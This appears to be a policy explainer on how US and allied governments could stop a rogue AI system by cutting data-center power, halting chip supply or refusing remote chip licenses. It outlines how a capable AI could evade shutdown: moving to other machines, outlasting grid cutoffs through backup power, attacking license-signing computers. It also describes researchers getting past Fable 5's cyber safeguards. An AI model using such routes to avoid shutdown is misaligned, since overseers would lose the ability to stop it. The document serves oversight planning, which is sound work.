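A president who ordered a shutdown would still need someone with the legal power and the equipment to carry it out, which may be a problem in the United States. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if officials decided tomorrow to stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". They consider the power grid a weak backstop at best. Their paper covers only American authority and only the facilities that serve frontier models.

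Legal requirements cause part of the delay, and Congress could remove them. The rest comes from the batteries, generators and power plants that companies install to keep their computers running if they lose grid power.

### Cutting power as the last of six steps

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses in order of escalation. Cutting off the grid comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

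| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the activity | Developer, or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the system from the network and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
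| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, can't respond or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Force network companies to cut off the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, building operator | One missed connection keeps the site online, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

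Cutting power from the grid matters only if the earlier steps fail. A developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or be unable to stop the system. Its passwords and monitoring tools might no longer be reliable. People might also take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable AI system could cause some of these failures, or move to other machines before an order took effect.

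In an example from the paper, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data center, a building whose owner rents space and power to other companies. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. The model's original developer can't switch the agent off, because the license gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

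The building's owner could unplug the machines but may know little about what its tenants run on them. The utility knows even less and has the least control over which machines lose power.

### What the law allows

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting a single industrial facility, and that it wasn't written to cover a building whose computers could, without anyone directing them, harm people thousands of miles away.

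The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has lately used them to keep power plants open. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how Trump had the Department of Energy use powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. This expanded the president's role at the expense of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the expert agency Congress put in charge of electricity markets and grid reliability.

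A president willing to stretch emergency powers that far might also try to use them to disconnect a data center. The utility would then have to decide whether to obey an order that a court might later throw out. It might obey anyway, as the owner of Japan's Hamaoka plant did, though that took about a week.

If private companies won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. A court order could overcome a data center operator's refusal, though getting one would take time. Much would depend on whom the order names, because a utility can open the breakers on its own side of the connection, but the operator controls the servers, batteries and generators.

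A data center operator can turn off its own machines without a judge's permission, so the legal gap may matter less than it seems. An operator would probably cooperate if shown good evidence that an AI agent in its data center was attacking hospitals. The gap becomes serious when the evidence is disputed or the operator fears that its other customers will sue.

Colgan and colleagues think a power-cutoff order could fail in five ways, and lack of legal authority is only one of them. For example, officials might not know where the AI system is running, or backup power might keep it going. The researchers criticize current proposals, including those for kill-switch laws, for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

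### What happens when the grid connection goes

An engineer who designs electrical systems for data centers described in POWER Magazine what happens when the grid supply fails. An electronic switch operates within a fraction of a cycle, which on the American grid is less than a sixtieth of a second. An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, then runs the equipment from batteries while the generators receive a signal to start, so the computers keep running without dropping a transaction.

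The batteries only have to supply power until the generators take over, so a few minutes' worth is usually enough. The generators typically burn diesel stored on site, which might last one to three days without a refill. They also have to power the cooling that the servers need.

Not every site has enough backup generators to keep everything running. A Texas law, for example, has special provisions for sites whose backup generators can meet at least half of their demand. A site that could meet only half would have to turn off many of its computers, but its operator could choose which ones to keep running.

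Data centers in Northern Virginia have twice shown how well backup power works. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which produced six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 0.066 seconds. The data centers' own controls switched them to backup power, which took about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid. The utility's equipment disconnected none of it, according to NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances*, which summarizes an investigation by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Sixty data centers switched to backup power, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*.

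A second, larger event began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when another high-voltage line in Northern Virginia failed and data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect, according to PJM, which operates the largest American grid region. Wharton (2026), a reliability engineering manager at PJM, put the total at about 3,800 MW and called it the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. That is roughly three times the estimated peak demand of Amazon's site in New Carlisle.

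Both events are good evidence that a sudden loss of grid power doesn't by itself stop a well-equipped data center. They are weaker evidence about a long cutoff, because the faults were brief and nobody was trying to stop the generators or keep fuel trucks away.

### Why a mass cutoff would have to be gradual

Disconnecting many data centers at once could also be dangerous, as the events in Virginia suggest. Power plants have to match demand from moment to moment, so when a large amount of demand suddenly disappears, they produce too much and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. In 2024 the effects were mild, and the frequency settled in about four minutes. In 2026, a type of disturbance that usually passes in milliseconds took more than ten minutes to resolve and affected power quality in several states, according to Uptime Institute's *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026).

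The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has estimated that its system would be at risk of failure if it lost more than about 2,600 MW of demand at once, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026). ERCOT figures presented at a NERC conference (2026) showed large customers totaling 5,728 MW already operating, counting only those that had gone through ERCOT's connection process. Some of these customers are industrial plants or cryptocurrency miners. Disconnecting all of them at once would remove more than twice the demand that ERCOT estimates it can lose without risking failure.

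Operators could avoid this by disconnecting sites in stages and reducing power generation as they went. A mass cutoff would then take some extra time, but it would still be possible. The problem is much smaller for a single data center, since few sites draw close to 2,600 MW.

Grid officials are mostly trying to keep data centers connected. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves Northern Virginia, has been working with technology companies to keep them on the grid during brief faults, and ERCOT has proposed rules for the same purpose. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC and PJM each sent FERC proposals on the reliability of large computing customers in November 2026. These efforts should make the grid safer, but none is meant to help anyone shut down a data center.

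### Data centers with their own power plants

Backup generators eventually run out of fuel, but a data center with its own gas-fired plant can keep running as long as the pipeline supplies gas.

More companies are choosing this arrangement because the grid can't connect them fast enough. Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines for a new facility in Texas, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. Amazon has also begun a gas-powered campus in the state. The Colossus data centers around Memphis already run on 57 gas turbines, according to Bode, a technology writer who covered a lawsuit over whether the data centers' owner had the necessary permits.

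The national figures are rougher. Hyman and Tilles, in *Will the Senate's BAAJA Bill Let AI Giants Outmuscle Utilities?*, mention a possible 40 to 50 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at proposed data centers. The bill would make such plants easier to build, but it could still change or fail in the House. McKibben, in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, cites an estimate by the environmental group Urgewald that about 37% of the gas plant capacity proposed over two years is linked to data centers. "Linked" can include plants that supply the public grid, so the share located at data centers must be lower. Many of these projects may never be built.

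In June 2026, FERC said that new data centers should bring their own power or use less when demand is high (Morales, 2026, *US energy regulator to order grid operators to expedite AI data center*). PJM, the largest US grid operator, wanted to go further, proposing that in a shortage, new data centers of 50 MW or more should lose power first unless they brought their own generation (Tom's Hardware, *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*). In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centers bear more of the burden during shortages (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*).

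Asking data centers to supply their own electricity helps ordinary customers because it leaves more for them. But it also rewards companies for installing equipment that lets a data center keep running when a utility cuts it off from the grid.

Authorities could still stop a site that has its own power plant. They could order the plant's operator to shut it down, send someone to open its breakers by hand, or have the pipeline company close a valve. TechRadar notes that the turbines will leave Anthropic heavily reliant on natural gas supplies. A private plant therefore makes a site depend on gas companies instead of the grid, and an emergency plan written for the electric utility wouldn't cover those companies.

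### The Texas law on disconnecting large customers

Texas has gone further than most places in preparing to cut off data centers. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 with the 2021 winter storm in mind. O'Donovan reports in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* that more than 200 people died in that storm, and millions lost heat while industrial sites kept their power. State Senator Phil King, who co-wrote the bill, told a hearing that this could "never, ever happen again".

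The law creates three arrangements that could reduce a data center's use of the grid:

- **Forced cuts.** When supply can't meet demand and the grid operator has to cut off customers, large non-critical users must accept cuts too. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* explains that this covers customers who connect to the high-voltage network after December 31, 2025. Utilities must prepare procedures for the cuts and install any equipment they need, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
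- **Emergency use of backup power.** Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may have the local utility tell a large customer either to run its backup generators or to use less power, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*.
- **Paid reductions.** Customers with a demand of at least 75 MW can volunteer to cut their use in an emergency. They get at least 24 hours' notice, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*.

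None of this gives anyone authority to stop an AI system. ERCOT can act only when electricity is short, so it could do nothing about a dangerous model when power is plentiful. A data center can also comply with an emergency order by starting its generators, which may keep all its computers running. This meets the law's purpose, which is to free electricity for homes.

The date in the law also leaves out most existing data centers, but coverage should grow. In February 2026, ERCOT had another 17,181 MW of large customers that were approved to start up or had finished their planning studies, three times the amount then operating. If those projects go ahead, many will have to accept forced cuts.

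Practical experience may therefore be the most useful thing Texas is building. Its utilities will have remote switches, procedures and lists of whom to call, and they will learn which customers respond. A later law could allow officials to use the same equipment against a dangerous AI system. It would need to name someone able to judge the danger, and it would have to cover generators as well as the grid, or the data center could switch to its generators as it does now.

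### From the decision to a dark building

A rough timeline helps to show where the hours would go. Suppose officials know which building a dangerous system is running in, but its operator refuses to help. The timing below rests on assumptions, not on records of a real case:

- A judge signs an order against the utility 12 hours after officials decide to act.
- The utility takes one hour to check the order and open its breakers.
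- The batteries last ten minutes, and the generators start within one.
- The diesel tanks hold enough for 48 hours at full load, and police turn fuel trucks away.
- A site with its own gas plant doesn't need the grid at all.

| Hours after the decision | No on-site power | Batteries and diesel generators | Own gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: judge signs the order | Running | Running | Running |
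| 13: utility cuts the connection | Dark | Running on backup | Running |
| 61: diesel runs out | Dark | Dark | Running |

If the site had batteries but no working generators, it would lose power about ten minutes after the utility acted. With generators, it would run for two and a half days after the decision. An operator who turned off half the computers could make the diesel last nearly twice as long and keep the rest running for more than four days.

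How long a data center could run without grid power also depends on whether fuel trucks can reach it. Diesel generators burn about 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW site would need around 7,000 gallons an hour, close to a full tanker truck. Police could easily block the trucks, but if they didn't, the site could run for as long as suppliers kept delivering.

Twelve hours may be optimistic for a disputed case with no precedent. If the judge took a week, even a building with no backup power would run for a week and an hour. The timeline also leaves out finding the system, which could take longer than everything else combined. OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face break-in, and in Colgan and colleagues' example, the agent operates for weeks before anyone notices.

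If the judge's order named the data center's operator instead of the utility, and the operator obeyed, staff could turn off the servers and stop the generators within perhaps an hour. All three buildings would then be shut down by hour 13. If the operator had agreed to help from the start, the buildings could be shut down within an hour of the decision.

If the operator defied the order, police could enter with an electrician and stop the generators or the gas plant by hand. At the diesel site, this could save up to 48 hours, while a faster ruling from the judge could save at most 12.

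## Halting chip supply and disabling chips remotely

Police and an electrician can shut down only one building at a time. A government that wanted to limit AI in many places at once might target chips instead, because very few companies can make them. It could block sales of new chips or require chipmakers to build in a way to turn them off after sale. Blocking sales would leave today's AI running for years. Turning off sold chips could work within days, but chipmakers did not design today's AI chips for it.

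### How long the existing chips would last

Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that the world had the equivalent of about 20.2 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of March 2026. According to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, the total has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year.

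When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year. The rate of permanent failure is probably lower, since technicians can get some faulty chips working again, but few companies publish their figures.

If nobody made another AI chip and 9% of the remaining ones failed each year, 91% would still work after one year, 83% after two, and 75% after three. The stock of March 2026 would shrink to about 15.2 million H100-equivalents by March 2029. The world total passed 15 million only around the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so three years of failures would undo about three months of growth.

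The effect on future growth would be much larger. If the trend held for those three years, capacity would grow about 36-fold, to more than 700 million H100-equivalents. Growth may well slow before then, but even a much slower trend would produce far more capacity than a world without new chips would have. Without new chips, a developer that wanted ten times as many for its next model would have to take them from somebody else, while a company that only serves finished models could keep using nearly all its existing chips.

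Better software would also make the frozen stock of chips more useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a plan for pausing large training runs, notes that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of capability. Developers could therefore keep improving their models on the chips they already had, though more slowly. But servers also need network switches, power supplies and cooling parts, and a halt that covered those too would shrink the usable stock faster than chip failures alone.

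### Which companies and governments control new chips

Making an advanced AI chip takes machines, materials and skills from several countries, and at some stages only one or a few companies can do the work.

| Stage | Leading companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei | United States; China |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, with lenses from Zeiss | Netherlands; Germany |
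| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |

ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. If TSMC stopped deliveries, buyers would run out of new chips within months. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already has, so the effect would come much later.

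Withholding maintenance would work faster than withholding new machines, because chipmaking machines need regular servicing. An early version of the Match Act, a bill in the US Congress on chipmaking equipment, would have stopped companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Eastland reported in December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the current version would let them service these machines with American permission.

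The United States can already hold up chips that a foreign company designed and a foreign factory made. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, factories and packaging companies anywhere in the world need an American license to transfer certain advanced chips, unless the chip's designer has an approved or authorized status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers based in Israel, among other countries, face immediate disruption if they don't already have approval. The US government can therefore stop some new supply by regulation, but it would need cooperation from Taiwan and others to keep chips from a determined country for long.

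American restrictions on chip sales to China, which began in 2022, are the closest thing to a real test of halting chip supply. Nvidia's chip sales to Chinese data centers have fallen almost to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Chinese companies have found ways around the restrictions, including renting Nvidia chips in other countries. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. China also makes its own chips, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is evidence that Chinese developers can still produce strong models. The restrictions have probably slowed these developers but haven't stopped them after four years.

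If all the chipmaking countries stopped production together, there would be far fewer ways to evade the halt, since nobody would be making chips to smuggle or rent. It would also hurt many more people who could retaliate.

### What China did in the Nexperia dispute

A 2025 dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia showed how quickly a country can retaliate through the chip supply chain. Nexperia, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips, and carmakers put hundreds of them in every vehicle. On September 29 the United States extended its export restrictions on blacklisted firms, including Wingtech, to companies at least half owned by them. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, saying it feared the company would move technology and production to China.

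On October 4, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Nexperia made many of its chips in Europe but sent about 70% of those to China for packaging, the step that turns a bare piece of silicon into a usable part. Within weeks, carmakers were running short of chips. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada.

The American and Chinese presidents met at the end of October. The United States then suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China began to allow exports for civilian use. The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it.

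China gained a good deal by withholding parts that cost a few cents each. Carmakers keep small stocks of these parts and can't finish a car without them. A halt in new AI chips would affect AI companies much more slowly, because their existing chips would keep working. If a government withheld AI chips and the other side retaliated by withholding car parts, that government's car factories might close long before the other side had to turn off any models.

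China could not make exactly the same move against AI chips, because most of their advanced packaging is done in Taiwan. But it could withhold other things, such as the rare earths used in motors and magnets. The dispute also hurt China, because its factory in Dongguan ran short of silicon after Nexperia's Dutch head office stopped sending it.

The Dutch government gave in after seven weeks, but that dispute was about one company's management, and it might have held out much longer if it had believed that an AI system threatened everyone. Still, any country that planned to use chip supply as a threat would need stocks of the cheap parts that its rivals could withhold in return.

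### Stop commands and operating licenses

Remote-disable hardware would avoid the long wait for old chips to fail. An outside party could stop or slow these chips by sending a command or by withholding permission. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a policy institute in Washington, proposed a version called "secure, governable" chips, which would run only with a valid operating license, a signed permission that expires. According to Axios, the institute thought versions of the technology already existed but needed to be made harder to bypass. It also thought countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip had the mechanism.

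A chip with a stop command runs until somebody orders it to stop. This works well if the chip is connected to a network and its owner cooperates, but badly if the owner has moved the chip or cut its connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

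A chip that needs an operating license stops working when the license expires unless somebody renews it. Authorities can refuse to renew the license without knowing where the chip is, so hiding the chip doesn't help its owner.

The choice also changes what happens when officials can't agree. The AI keeps running while they argue about whether to send a stop command, but if they are still arguing about renewing a license when it expires, the chips stop. Japan's reactors stayed closed after Fukushima in much the same way. Under licensing, a technical fault or an ordinary political quarrel could also stop useful AI services that nobody considered dangerous.

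### How a license would work

Petrie's design goes through these steps:

1. The chip generates a random number that it will use only once, and the owner sends the number to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
2. If the authorizer approves, it uses a secret key to sign a license for that number.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. The public key can confirm that a license is genuine but can't produce a new one.
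4. A valid license adds to the chip's usage allowance, and each operation the chip performs subtracts from it.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old license. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because someone could carry the number out and the license back on a storage device.

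Licenses could also slow a chip without stopping it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes them as temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or continues at reduced capacity.

The amount of use each license allows determines how fast a shutdown would be. If each license allows one day of full use, chips running at full speed stop within a day of the authorizer's refusal, provided their owner has no other license in reserve. That is faster than waiting two days for a data center's diesel to run out. If each license allows a month, a dangerous system could run for weeks. An owner could also stretch a license by running the chips more slowly, because the counter measures work rather than time.

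Very short licenses would carry a different risk, because a broken connection between the authorizer and a data center could stop hospital software or a bank's fraud checks. Petrie suggests making licenses last for days, so that engineers have time to restore the connection or deliver new licenses by another route. Petrie's earlier design, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), would ideally let a chip store several licenses to avoid interruptions. But an owner with four unused weekly licenses could keep running the chip for four weeks after the authorities refused to issue more.

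The 2024 design relies on firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, so manufacturers could add it to some existing products. The 2025 design is harder to defeat but needs new chips. It would spread thousands of small checking circuits across each chip, each handling a minor but essential task, such as moving data across the chip. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the rest of the chip.

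That would be hard, but nobody has shown that it would be impossible for a government with its own chip engineers. Petrie's main goal is more modest: to prevent a secret private project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A few unlocked chips would not defeat the system, because frontier training needs many thousands.

### Sharing the power to renew

If one government held the only signing key, other countries would have good reason to refuse the chips. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key, which would change how many governments have to agree on a shutdown.

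Suppose there are *n* keyholders and a renewal needs signatures from *k* of them. The chips stop once *n* − *k* + 1 holders refuse, because fewer than *k* are left to sign. With five holders and three signatures needed, any three holders can stop the chips, and the other two can't renew, even for chips inside their own borders.

In an ordinary shutdown, each government has to turn off its own data centers, and one that refuses can keep its AI running. With shared keys, a large enough group can stop the chips of a government that disagrees, and all its members have to do at that moment is decline to sign.

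The number of signatures matters a great deal. In the table below, each of five holders has a 70% chance of refusing to sign in a real emergency and a 5% chance in a false alarm. These percentages are invented, and the table assumes that each holder decides independently.

| Signatures needed to renew | Who can stop the chips | Chance of a stop in a real emergency | Chance of a stop in a false alarm |
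|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | All five together | 17% | Almost zero |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | 84% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | Any two | 97% | 2% |
| 5 of 5 | Any one | 99.8% | 23% |

Requiring all five signatures to renew makes a shutdown nearly certain in an emergency, but it also lets any one government threaten to stop everybody's chips whenever it wants something. Requiring only one makes the system almost useless, because a single government that wants to continue can renew for everyone. Three or four out of five seems sensible under these assumptions. In practice the holders would talk to one another and read the same intelligence, so they would probably make the same mistakes more often than the table implies.

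With key-sharing, governments still need to reach an agreement, but they do it earlier, when they decide who will hold the keys and whether to allow unlicensed chips in their countries. That may be easier than agreeing in the middle of a crisis, because nobody yet knows whose AI system will go wrong. But a government that expects the others to outvote it has a reason to stay out.

The holders could also use their keys selectively. Each license applies to a particular chip, so three holders could renew the licenses for their own chips and refuse to renew those of the other two. A system meant to restrain all of them would then help some countries take the lead. Petrie leaves open how the holders should decide, and this may be a harder problem than designing the circuits.

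### The "Pause Button" plan

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines licensing with other controls. One co-author is from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. The plan would stop training runs that exceed an agreed limit on computation, such as 10²⁵ operations. An expert panel would revise the limit as algorithms improved.

Under their plan, a national regulator or treaty body would issue each chip a budget of operations. It would normally renew the budget automatically, but could refuse if someone moved the chip to a prohibited country, if the owner had links to a banned organization, or if the risk from AI had risen. They mention Intel as a partial precedent because it can turn on extra features in some Xeon processors after selling them.

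They say firmware licensing could be ready within about a year but would offer little protection against skilled tampering. A stronger version, which would seal each AI chip in a box with a second processor that checks its work, needs several years of research. They also don't assume that governments have the political will to use any of these controls.

A limit on each chip can't by itself enforce a limit on training, because a developer can divide the work among many chips. An H100 doing a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need almost 800 years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand of them could do it in a month, each doing only a ten-thousandth of the work. The regulator would have to add up the work of all the chips in a project, even if the developer had spread them over many buildings or registered them under different names.

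Simple licenses also can't block training while still letting chips serve users. The 2024 firmware design was meant only to turn chips on or off, not to give finer control over how owners use them. A regulator could refuse licenses for a building known to train models and renew them for a building known to serve users. But the owner could then start training in the building that still had licenses, so the regulator would also need inspectors.

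### What the Chip Security Act would require

The United States is close to requiring companies to track exported AI chips, but not to requiring them to make chips that the government can turn off remotely.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, Eastland reported. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but it still has to pass this one, and the president has to sign it.

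The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking whether anyone has illegally diverted an exported AI chip. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House in June, would give the department a year to do this. Companies could comply through inspections, statements from a trusted American firm that it still has the chips, or a signal that shows roughly where each chip is. The signal method measures how long a message takes to travel to the chip and back. CAIS Action Fund says this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update.

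Huizenga's text also limits what the department could demand. The section cannot be read as directing it to require features that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, which leaves out the American data centers where much of the world's frontier training takes place. Eastland reported that the bill had changed only slightly since, but Congress has not yet released the final text.

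Huizenga's text of the Act limits what the Commerce Department can require under this section. It doesn't prohibit a chipmaker from building a kill switch, or stop Congress from requiring one in another law. CAIS Action Fund's statement that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches is therefore too strong.

Congressman Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, co-sponsored the Act. Reuters reported in 2025 that his original plan would also have stopped chips from starting up without a proper license. The Act doesn't include that requirement. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would restore it, with each advanced processor checking its license before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

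Tracking would still be useful to anyone who later wanted to shut chips down. Officials can't cut the power to a building if they don't know it is full of smuggled chips. If the Act passes, they might find out which country a missing chip is in, but they would have to rely on that country's government to act.

### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025, shortly after China's government accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in its chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*), the company denied it in a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Nvidia argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would be a permanent weakness, which hackers and hostile governments would eventually learn to use.

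The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly objects to the Chip Security Act, arguing that even location checks could create new weaknesses in the systems that use the chips. CAIS Action Fund replies that the checks would run separately from the chip's main work, could not stop the chip or read its data, and would use secure channels that Nvidia already offers its customers.

That is a fairly good answer for location checks, since someone who broke into a well-designed tracking system would learn only which region a chip was in. It is not an answer for operating licenses, which would deliberately give an outside party the power to stop the chip. Supporters of licenses have to argue that they add enough safety to justify this weakness.

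Nvidia has become more flexible about tracking. Its industry association told Congress in March 2026 that the Act's requirements might be infeasible. But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". On November 30, after weeks of scandal over its links to a customer under investigation for smuggling, Nvidia said that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its tracking software. It has made no similar concession on kill switches.

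### Who might steal or misuse the keys

Anyone who stole enough signing keys could issue unlimited licenses and keep every chip running, and destroying enough keys could permanently disable every chip. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in specially protected hardware, storing backup copies in several countries and using different keys for different batches of chips. Backups make it harder to destroy a key, but they also give thieves more copies to target.

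The number of licenses makes the keys harder to protect. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand checking circuits each, and two licenses per circuit every day. That would require two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. People could not approve them one by one, so the keys would have to be stored on computers that sign automatically. An AI system that had escaped human control would have good reason to attack those computers.

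Officials could reduce this risk by separating the approval of renewals from the signing. For example, staff from several countries might meet once a day to approve the next day's renewals, and the signing computers would stop if the approval didn't arrive. An intruder who took over those computers might still be able to sign renewals without approval, so they would need very strong protection.

### Buyers who choose other chips

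Customers might prefer a slightly worse chip if they could buy it without a license requirement. Trade groups already make this argument against tracking, saying it would cede more of the world market to Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Nvidia and AMD also argue that overly broad restrictions could make China develop its own chips faster, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* reported. Both companies have an interest in arguing this because the restrictions would reduce their sales, but they could still be right.

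CAIS Action Fund replies that tracking could increase American exports, because officials would be more willing to approve sales if they could tell where the chips went. It adds that China can't yet make enough chips to supply the world. For the next few years, most foreign buyers would probably accept tracking because they have no better choice.

They might react differently to an operating license. Europeans were already worried about depending on American AI after the June order against Anthropic, and a chip that Washington could turn off would worry them much more. Shared keys might reassure them, especially if their own governments held some, but would not reassure China, which could require its companies to buy from Huawei.

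Competition can weaken such rules even after they become law. Huizenga's text, for example, would let the Commerce Department waive the tracking requirement if enough untracked foreign chips were available and the rule burdened American companies too much. A law on operating licenses would probably face pressure for a similar exception.

### Chips without the mechanism

Remote-disable hardware wouldn't help with chips built without it. Manufacturers could send firmware updates to some older chips, but the owners would have to install them, and owners who planned to ignore a shutdown would have the least reason to install them.

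Fast growth would help with this problem. Suppose every AI chip sold from January 2028 needed an operating license, and world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year. Even if no older chips failed, they would make up only 30% of capacity after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three.

Even a small share could be a lot of computing power. On the same trend, the world would have about 160 million H100-equivalents in chips that run without licenses in January 2028, eight times as many as in March 2026. If 9% of them failed each year, about 120 million would still work in 2031. Refusing to renew licenses would stop nearly all the newer chips, but anyone with enough of the older ones could still train a model larger than any that exists today.

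Governments would have to find those older chips and shut them down one building at a time. For this reason, one draft treaty would have countries gather them in monitored facilities. The search would be large, because Epoch's data on the biggest AI sites covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026.

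## What a shutdown would cost

Even if officials could find and stop the right chips, they would still have to decide whether stopping them was worth the harm. One good recent case to learn from is June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw one of the most capable AI models on public sale, leaving its users without it for 19 days.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

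Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, Anthropic was ordered to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order. The order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

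Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationalities in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Even the National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos, lost access, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*.

Anthropic complied but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow flaw should not force the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its later tests gave it a fairly good case, since all eight other models it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit.

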